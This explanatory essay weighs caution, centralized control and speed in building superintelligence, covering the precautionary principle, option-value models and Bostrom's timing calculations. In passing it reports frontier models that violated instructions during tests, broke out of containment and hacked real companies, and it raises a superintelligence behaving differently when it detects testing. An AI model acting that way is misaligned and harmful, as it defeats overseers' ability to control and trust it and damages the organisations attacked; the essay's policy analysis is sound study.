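# Humility, Decisive Control or Speed: How to Build AI That May Exceed Human Abilities

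## What do humility, control and speed mean in the building of AI?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No one has built it yet, but several companies are trying, and the people who expect them to succeed disagree about how to build it. Some argue that humans understand the technology too poorly to build it at full speed. Some want one authority, perhaps a government or a treaty body, to decide who may build it and how. Others want it as soon as possible, because they expect great benefits and think delay is also dangerous. People in every camp appeal to the limits of human knowledge, so it matters what they mean by humility, control and speed.

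### What the developers are building

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) defines superintelligence by comparison with artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI can quickly learn to do nearly every intellectual task about as well as an intelligent person, or better. A superintelligence can quickly learn to do these tasks far better than people can, except for those like noughts and crosses, which people already do almost perfectly. The definition covers only ability, so a system could meet it without being conscious. The companies nearest to building one are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

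Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Current systems do not always do so. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, mentions reports that frontier models violated their instructions during tests and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked real companies. Even perfect alignment would not make a system harmless because, as Nielsen points out, an entirely obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage on the orders of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

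Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design their own successors, with less and less human involvement, but people use the term loosely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for AI speeding up the development of later AI, which has begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that builds its successor with no human intervention, which has not happened.

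### Why the question is now practical

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own range was wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR guessed that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. METR also gave reasons to doubt the figure: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most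 useful.

OpenAI's figures, published the same month, come from its researchers' daily work. In October its coding agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, finished an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. The article also reports that for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI launched in September, the researchers on pretraining (the first stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's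 coding assistant.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses much the same data to argue that AI agents are less capable than benchmarks suggest. According to Naam, agents succeed four times out of five on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates from benchmark scores had implied tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI can already do research unattended. They are weaker evidence against the idea that AI speeds up the people who supervise it, since a researcher who runs several agents at once and discards the failures may still gain a good deal.

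On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs step by step, and the Lean community certified it within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands it. So people can sometimes verify work that they cannot follow. That is encouraging, but mathematics is a favourable case, and nobody has a comparable way to check that a new AI system is safe.

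Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement, and he rejects a "handover" of society to AI. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he insisted in a follow-up that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with the thrust of the post but noted that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. The exchange is typical of the mood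 at the end of 2026, when alarm has become common among the people building AI but there is still little agreement about what to do.

### Humility and caution

The philosophers Dennis Whitcomb, Heather Battaly, Jason Baehr and Daniel Howard-Snyder, in *Intellectual Humility* (2017), describe humility as owning one's limitations. A humble person notices and admits the weak spots in their own thinking, cares about them and tries to address them. This doesn't require a low opinion of oneself. Applied to AI, epistemic humility means holding beliefs no more firmly than the evidence allows and planning for the chance of being wrong.

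*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a small example of humility. AI agents had done some very well-specified software jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, and had done them better than most people expected. A researcher at METR publicly concluded that their earlier forecast had been too low, and admitting this limitation meant expecting faster progress.

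Overconfidence has a long record in this field too. Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They also compare two later writers. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, held that a radical transformation by superintelligent machines was bound to come. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected much the same future but held the belief more humbly, considering it likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible.

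Unlike humility, caution is a policy of choosing slower or more reversible actions to avoid grave harm, and a person can adopt it in any state of mind. A health minister might admit that she cannot say how likely an AI catastrophe is, or whether two years of delay would make one less likely, but she knows that patients are dying of diseases that AI might help to cure. She votes to press on and writes down beforehand what evidence would make her stop. (Bostrom has worked out comparisons of this sort at length.) A campaigner might be certain that any superintelligence would kill everyone, and be unable to name an observation that would change his mind. He demands a permanent ban. The ban could still be the right policy, but he did not reach it through humility.

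Getting from ignorance to a policy requires further premises about how bad a mistake in each direction would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether waiting would teach people anything. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more, so delay has it only if waiting would teach them something. The choice is harder under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model that would yield them. The minister is close to that position, and her choice to press on does not follow directly from her ignorance, nor would a choice to wait.

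### Control over machines and control over people

"Control" has two senses in these debates, and speakers switch between them without saying so. Human control means that people can understand, correct and stop AI systems, and keep deciding society's course. Decisive control means that one state, company, coalition or treaty body can decide who builds the most capable AI, and how.

Wang's warning is about human control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is referring to decisive control when he says that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" (quoted in TVW). He thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. He worries that people will get nearly everything they read or hear through AI, so whoever controls AI will also control what reaches them.

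Either kind of control can exist without the other. Many rival developers could each control their own systems without having any say over the rest, and a single world authority could shut out every rival but then lose control of the one superintelligence it had built. Progress on human control can make decisive control more dangerous, because a would-be tyrant wants an obedient machine. This could lead to lock-in, where later generations cannot undo a choice of values, rulers or institutions.

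### Who holds which view

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for caution because he fears most that AI capabilities will outrun the means of keeping them safe. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* recounts that in an essay of 12 September he urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures can catch up. This approach, called pacing, slows capability gains without stopping them. A pause halts some kind of training or deployment, for a set time or until developers meet a condition. Advocates of caution also favor if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model shows a stated capability.

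Senator Bernie Sanders would leave the decision to one government. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. Sanders fears that AI will escape human control, and he does not trust the companies' owners to prevent it. Though his motive is caution, the act is a form of decisive control because it would bind every developer within American reach, whether or not they agreed. It would not bind China, which is why Fithian also wants an international deal. Others want decisive control so that their own side can build superintelligence first and set the terms.

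President Donald Trump is the most powerful supporter of acceleration, the view that developers should build capable AI as fast as possible, or at least that no one should deliberately slow them. He opposed Amodei's call, as did Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia. TVW reports that Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation and prefers a voluntary scheme in which developers let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. His chief fear is that China will win. Other supporters of speed talk more about curing disease and ending scarcity, and some want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technology development.

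### Five things that nobody knows

The most familiar uncertainty is when superintelligence will arrive. In December 2024 Nielsen offered a "weakly-held guess" of one to three decades, with a considerable chance that it would come earlier or later than that. Wang now says it is arriving, and Naam thinks data from real work are evidence against such forecasts. The case for caution requires only the possibility that the date is near, while the case for decisive control requires more. An emergency authority is hard to justify, and harder to keep honest, if the emergency is thirty years away.

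How fast AI will improve once it does most of the research is a separate question. METR saw no major bottleneck that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. The case for decisive control depends heavily on AI improving suddenly. If the first developer to automate research gets far ahead of everyone else within months, who that developer is may determine the outcome. Supporters of speed who expect society to adapt along the way are counting on more gradual improvement.

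The case for pacing also depends on how hard alignment is. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that nobody yet has a safe way to build superintelligence, and that the median estimate among surveyed researchers was about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. OpenAI likewise says that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Pacing makes most sense if alignment is hard but can be solved with a few more years of work. If alignment is easy, delay achieves little. If present methods cannot solve it, slowing down only postpones the disaster, and the case for an enforceable ban becomes stronger.

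People also disagree, and are often unsure, about what is valuable. The humblest argument for speed starts from this uncertainty. In a 2025 letter, which SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025) reprints, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called it an open question what people will direct superintelligence towards. He proposed giving everyone a personal superintelligence to pursue what they value in their own lives, and contrasted this with central direction. The argument supports wide distribution better than haste, since a company could spread the technology widely and still build it slowly. It also challenges anyone who seeks decisive control, because they would have to choose for everybody else. Cautious people can cite the same uncertainty as a reason to keep large choices open.

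The last uncertainty is how states and companies will behave. The case for acceleration assumes that rivals will not stop, as in the argument that "if we don't do it, China will". Pacing depends on the hope that enough of them will stop, and a treaty on the hope that they will keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs the AI safety start-up Neolithic, replies to the China argument in Common Dreams that China worries about existential risk too and that it is premature to give up on international policy. Either side can cite Anthropic's conduct. Its chief executive called for a slowdown in the same weeks that METR was documenting the company's acceleration. When Anthropic then withheld the details, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said they were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked showing other developers how to go faster.

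## Does ignorance justify going slowly?

Because so much is unknown, many people conclude that AI developers should wait until more is known. Environmental lawyers have debated this reasoning for more than forty years as the precautionary principle, and economists have worked out when it holds. It holds only if people would use the delay to learn something or to make the technology safer.

### The precautionary principle

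The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a possible harm without waiting for proof of it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein shows in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) how widely its versions differ. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein considers this a truism, though a useful one, because some people demand certainty. In the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

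The weak version lets a government regulate an AI model before anyone has proved that it is dangerous, but doesn't settle whether the government should, or how strictly. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls.

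Other versions demand much more. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The First European Seas at Risk Conference declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even slight doubt about safety is reason enough to stop. The legal scholar Richard Stewart describes a "prohibitory" version, under which governments ban any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its backers show that it poses no appreciable risk. This version would require a ban on superintelligence, since nobody can show that today.

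Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Doing nothing also creates risks, so regulators who applied the principle evenly would have to forbid every option, including doing nothing. A government that stops AI development may deprive patients of treatments that AI would have found. If a less careful rival then builds the technology first, the government may have brought about the catastrophe it feared. In practice, Sunstein argues, regulators get an answer from the principle only by ignoring some of the risks.

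He attributes this selective attention to habits of mind. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, believe that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. It is hard to tell whether these habits make people too cautious about AI or not cautious enough. Films have made murderous machines easy to imagine, while nobody can identify the patients who will die because a drug hasn't been discovered. But nobody has lived through a disaster caused by superintelligence, so people may also take the danger too lightly.

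In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), Noah Sachs defends the strong principle as a rule about the burden of proof, which makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. This is a good reply, but a partial one. Drug companies already have to show that their products are safe, and although sick people are harmed by the wait, the rule is not generally seen as paralyzing. But a regulator must still decide how much proof is enough, and that decision involves the same trade-off between the two kinds of risk. Regulators have decades of experience with drug trials, whereas nobody knows what adequate proof would look like for superintelligence. The burden of proof could therefore amount to a permanent ban, which anyone who wants it should defend directly.

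Setting a threshold doesn't remove the difficulty. Some ethicists, for example, want people to take precautions for any AI system whose probability of being sentient exceeds a certain level. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Tom McClelland objects that the estimates have such wide margins of error that nobody can confidently place a system above or below that level. Likewise, a government that resolved to act on any catastrophe with a probability above 1% wouldn't know whether to act if its advisers' estimates ran from 0.1% to 20%.

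Sunstein later proposed narrower principles for the gravest cases. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A government might do this without slowing AI development, by funding ways to halt a dangerous system. Where the harm could be catastrophic, he recommends special precautions against the worst case. He argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that people sometimes underrate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. He also relies on the distinction between risks with known probabilities and dangers whose probabilities are unknown.

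### Planning for the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. It is attractive under deep uncertainty because it requires no probabilities. The philosopher John Rawls, who made it famous, thought it reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities and cares little for anything above the minimum that the safe option guarantees, and when the other options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept.

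For superintelligence, the argument depends on how much people care about the gains, even if they agree completely about how little anyone knows. Someone who thinks humanity would do well enough without the technology can use maximin to reject it. That reasoning doesn't work for the health minister who will not give up the hope of new cures, because for her the safe option also means a great loss.

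Sunstein calls maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, but *Maximin* (2020) describes four conditions under which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is so bad or so likely that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend eliminating it, so maximin adds little. The third is a distribution with "fat tails", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even under Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein sees a difficulty if removing the danger means giving up very large gains.

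*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case: ambiguity-aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, and risk-avoidance, giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the odds are known. The paper argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. If so, an opponent of superintelligence doesn't need to claim ignorance of the odds. He could accept a precise 5% chance of catastrophe and still refuse the gamble, but he would then be refusing because of his attitude to risk rather than out of humility.

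Maximin also requires counting the worst case of abstaining. If one country abstains and a careless rival builds superintelligence anyway, the worst outcome of abstaining is about as bad as the worst outcome of building, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

### What waiting is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the standard economic argument for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry gave a similar one the same year. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing wild land. A government that lets someone build on a wild valley cannot get the wilderness back, but if it leaves the valley alone, it can still allow building next year. If it may learn in the meantime how much the wilderness is worth, preservation has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This is true even if the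 government is not averse to risk.

Economists call this kind of option value quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it exists only when people are uncertain, cannot undo the action, and have an opportunity to learn. The OECD also notes that a policy can itself have irreversible costs. Delaying AI would do some irreversible harm, since a patient who dies during the delay will not benefit from a cure that arrives afterwards.

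A simple example shows how much depends on the learning. Suppose that a government must decide whether to let a company build a powerful AI system. If the system is safe, it brings a benefit b of 100. If it is dangerous, it causes a catastrophe with a loss L of 1,000, and the probability p of that is 0.05. The expected value of building now is

(1 − p)b − pL = 95 − 50 = 45.

Never building is worth 0, so on these numbers building now is better than a ban.

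The government can also wait for a few years, at a cost c of 10, while researchers study the design. If the system is dangerous, they find out with probability s, and the government drops the project. If they find nothing, it goes ahead. Waiting is then worth

(1 − p)b − (1 − s)pL − c = 35 + 50s.

This is more than 45 whenever spL exceeds c, which here means s is above 0.2. If the researchers would catch half of all dangerous systems, waiting is worth 60, compared with 45 for not waiting. If they would catch none, waiting is worth only 35, because the government has delayed without learning anything.

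Real tests also raise false alarms. Suppose that the researchers wrongly condemn a safe system with probability f, and that the government then drops it for good. Waiting now costs f(1 − p)b in lost benefits as well as c, so it wins only if

spL > c + f(1 − p)b.

With s at 0.5 and f at 0.2, the left side is 25 and the right side is 29, so building now is better, by 45 to 41.

The reason is that most systems that fail the test are safe. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would be dangerous, and the researchers would catch 25 of them. They would also wrongly flag 190 of the 950 safe ones. A system that fails the test therefore has only about a 12% chance of being dangerous. The government is still right to drop it, but only narrowly, since building is a bad bet at any risk above about 9%. On average the information is worth 6, less than the 10 the government gave up to get it.

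The result changes if the government responds to an alarm by investigating again. Suppose it spends another 10 on a second study, which settles the matter. Waiting is then worth about 58 and is easily the best choice. So a pause that ends with a serious review can be worthwhile even when a pause that becomes a ban after the first bad result is not.

Researchers may use the time to make the system safer as well as to find out whether it is safe. Each percentage point they take off the probability of catastrophe is worth 11 in this example, so one point would offset the whole delay. Pacing relies largely on this kind of progress, which requires researchers who know what to work on and can do it without building the system they are worried about.

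The numbers are invented, and small changes to them can change which option is best. With the same imperfect test, and a government that drops whatever fails the test, the best option is to build now if p is below about 6%, wait if it is between about 6% and 12%, and ban if it is higher. Someone who can say only that the risk is between 2% and 20% could defend any of the three. They might average over the range, but under deep uncertainty people disagree about how to weight it. The harm done by waiting is just as open to dispute. Bostrom's models, for example, include the deaths that occur while the world waits.

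Higher stakes do not always favour waiting either. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, building now is far worse than a ban, and waiting, testing and then building is also worse unless the test catches about 87% of dangerous systems. Maximin leads to a ban even with the original numbers, because a government that waits and then misses the danger ends up with −1,010, slightly worse than the −1,000 it risks by building at once. So an appeal to the worst case supports a temporary pause only if people can expect to have very good tests by the end of it.

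### Does anyone learn without building?

In the example, the researchers learn about the system before anyone builds it. Michael Hanemann points out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption. In their model, information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann calls this "independent learning". This assumption suits a valley, because botanists can study its plants while it stays wild, but it much less obviously suits an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

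The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Both sides of the AI debate can use this argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Cautious people stress that society should act early because control gets harder with time, while those who favour speed stress that early rules will be bad because people learn a technology's effects only by using it.

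In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock discuss a related difficulty, which scholars call the "pacing problem", that technology often advances faster than the law. They argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want radical efforts to keep society's options open. That does not require delay, because a government could build its capacity to respond while development continues at full speed. In some circumstances a long delay would close options, for instance by letting a rival take the lead.

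The economist Joshua Gans draws a different lesson in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. He agrees that new technologies often have consequences that are hard to reverse, but he wants more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover the harms while they can still limit them. Recent experience partly supports this, since developers learned of the break-outs from containment by testing their own models, though those models harmed the companies they hacked.

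### Two models of adoption

Two economic models of AI adoption also differ mainly over how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it damages every sector that uses it, in proportion to the technology's capability. If the disaster strikes, some sectors can return to the old technology and others cannot.

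Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes people a little more confident that none will. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors have switched to the new technology, on the grounds that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widely used.

In its simplest form, their rule is that a sector should switch once

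N − O > μλη [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The expression in brackets is the loss to a trapped sector, which consists of the old technology's future output plus the amount by which the new technology's future damage exceeds its output. The damage is δ times output, the growth rates are g_O and g_N, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

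Surprisingly, the rule implies that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage is large. Faster improvement makes an eventual disaster worse. It also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. The sectors with the least to lose should switch early and the rest later, and the pace should pick up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

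Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with numbers. They assume a 20% chance of disaster. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. Under these assumptions, adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth delays the end of adoption but brings its start forward. By their formula, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years in the faster case and about 18 in the slower one.

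These figures depend on assumptions that favor delay. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses almost nothing by ignoring it for the first few years. Delaying a model that already helps doctors or programmers would forgo those benefits from the start. The example also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so it supports slow deployment, and a pause in training would need a separate argument.

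Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge that faster growth favours faster adoption if the damage is small compared with output, and that it can do so if regulation prevents misuse. They assume that society is neutral about risk, and note that Charles Jones's model of AI and extinction gives very different answers depending on how averse to risk people are.

Acemoglu and Lensman make a stronger case about private firms. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, even if it understands the danger perfectly. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform can profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A tax at the same rate in every sector would slow adoption but could not correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until people are confident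 enough that it is safe. This argument requires much weaker assumptions than the forty-year timetable, because it would hold in any economy where firms can leave others to bear the damage.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. Gans calls their version "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover a harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that people find out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

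Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 100 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 1,000. A planner who thinks harm 15% likely expects to lose 50 by adopting it everywhere in the first period. But full adoption will reveal the truth. If society can then reverse course, it will keep AI only if it is safe, and with a discount factor of 0.9 this prospect is worth 76.5. The planner should adopt AI at once, despite being pessimistic about it. On Gans's payoffs this holds up to a probability of about 17%. (The manuscript of January 2024 has a minus sign in the formula where the payoffs require a plus, which would put the limit at 21%.)

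If society cannot reverse adoption, learning is most useful at intermediate levels, because people learn nothing without any adoption and cannot act on what they learn after full adoption. On the same numbers, and with no chance to learn, a planner who thinks harm is 9% likely would adopt AI everywhere, while one who thinks it is 11% likely would adopt it nowhere. If they can learn by doing, they should aim for much closer levels of adoption, about 57% and 44% respectively.

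Gans works out how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period, compared with having no chance to learn:

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for pessimists, unless they are very pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

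Acemoglu and Lensman's call for delay fits the case in which people learn about a technology in the lab and society cannot take it back once it is released. Gans also finds a precautionary motive in that case, but he doubts that a laboratory can reveal the harms that matter. His examples in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, include misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement of workers. These harms depend on how millions of people react, which a laboratory cannot reproduce.

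Gans also suggests that governments could fund alternative kinds of AI even while one kind dominates the market, which would ease the Collingridge dilemma. Markets and scientific prizes tend to concentrate effort on a few designs, and by the time a design proves harmful, its rivals may be too far behind to replace it. Gans cites research on nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped the industry for a long time and made it somewhat less safe and efficient.

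### Learning about superintelligence

Gans's argument is persuasive for the harms he has in mind, which he describes as not unprecedented in recent history, but much weaker for superintelligence. In his model, society suffers the damage for one period, notices it and decides what to do next. Learning by doing can therefore protect people only from dangers that first appear in a form they can survive, because after human extinction, or a seizure of power that nobody can reverse, there is no next period in which to use the lesson.

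Acemoglu and Lensman can assume that people recognize misuses of a technology before most of the economy adopts it, because some people are already using it. Lab learning about superintelligence lacks this early evidence, because nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves before somebody builds one. A pause might therefore last for years without answering the main question.

A compromise is to build in stages and test each stage in confinement. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) recommend something similar in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Under their proposal, a regulator either releases a new algorithm at once or first tests it in a sandbox, a restricted setting, and uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that a tax on harm would not work, because developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe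 what the developers expect.

Testing in stages works only if the early stages resemble the later ones. Gans makes the same point about laboratories, which are informative only when the process under study works the same way outside them. A superintelligence might behave differently from its weaker predecessors, particularly if it can tell when people are testing it. This is a reason to keep each step small, though nobody knows how small would be enough.

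Whether ignorance justifies delay also depends on what people hope to find out. McClelland distinguishes questions that ordinary research can gradually answer from those that resist it, and puts machine consciousness in the second group. Waiting for an answer to that question would mean waiting indefinitely. By contrast, researchers can already check how often a monitoring system catches a model that violates its instructions, because such systems and models exist. It is harder to find out whether the same system would still work on an AI far more capable than its overseers, and two more years of experiments on current models might settle little. Those who call for a pause of a given length should be able to say which questions they expect to answer in that time, and what they would do if the answers were bad.

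## What is the case for building it quickly?

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that transformed medicine might save many of them. Supporters of building it quickly regard these deaths as a harm of delay. Whether a delay is still justified depends on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe and on whose lives count.

### Is delay a form of murder?

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay against pessimism about technology. Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls it "a form of murder" to keep an AI from existing when it could have prevented deaths. In a reply published the next day, a writer in Fortune (2023) doubted that anyone wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The doubt is less convincing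 now, because a pause on the most capable general models would slow their medical uses too, but the question about the lives AI might end is still a good one.

Delaying AI is not murder, just as a regulator who holds back a new drug for testing does not murder the patients who die in the meantime, even if the drug turns out to work. And if failing to prevent foreseeable deaths counts as murder, so does releasing a system that foreseeably might kill people. Calling delay murder therefore can't settle whether to build quickly without a comparison of the deaths each choice might cause.

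About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance if the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A year's delay could easily do that if the risk is 10% or 20% and safety research is going well, but it would not if nobody learned anything in that time.

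### Risky surgery

Counting deaths leaves out how long the survivors would live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life instead and finds a much stronger case for speed. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette, which a healthy person has no reason to play. The surgery may kill the patient at once, but without it the small daily risk of dying adds up, and the disease will be fatal before long.

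His calculation takes a person-affecting view, which means that it considers only the interests of people who already exist. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it now increases their life expectancy whenever

x < 1 − L₀/L₁,

where L₀ is the average number of years they have left without superintelligence and L₁ is the number they would have with it. Bostrom puts L₀ at 40. For L₁ he supposes that new medicine would keep everybody's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

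If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%, so the startling figure depends on the very long lives. But the break-even risk is still 77% for someone who gives the treatments only a one-in-ten chance of working and otherwise expects no gain, because that person should expect 176 years on average.

The calculation is the same if the treatments certainly work but only a tenth of humanity ever receives them, though nine people in ten would then take the risk without benefiting. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of people who die. One reader pointed out that even killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then pass the test, because the average would be 42 years. Other readers objected that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the machines.

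### How long is it worth waiting?

The break-even formula compares building now with never building. A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it, so Bostrom next supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. His solution amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the yearly rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). r is the rate of safety progress, which equals −ln(1 − g) if research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year.

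If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, delay stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19% (P*). At that point, another year's work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is eight months, and from 50% it is about nine years.

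Both very fast and very slow progress on safety favor an early launch. Bostrom's rule is to launch at once if the risk of extinction is below a threshold, P*. If researchers halve the risk every year, P* is about 3%, and they can bring the risk down to that level from 20% in two and a half years. If they remove only 1% of the risk each year, P* is 69%, so the rule is to launch at once even with a 50% chance of extinction, because waiting achieves so little. If safety never improves, the rule is to launch even at 95%, since a 5% chance of 1,400 years gives 70 years on average.

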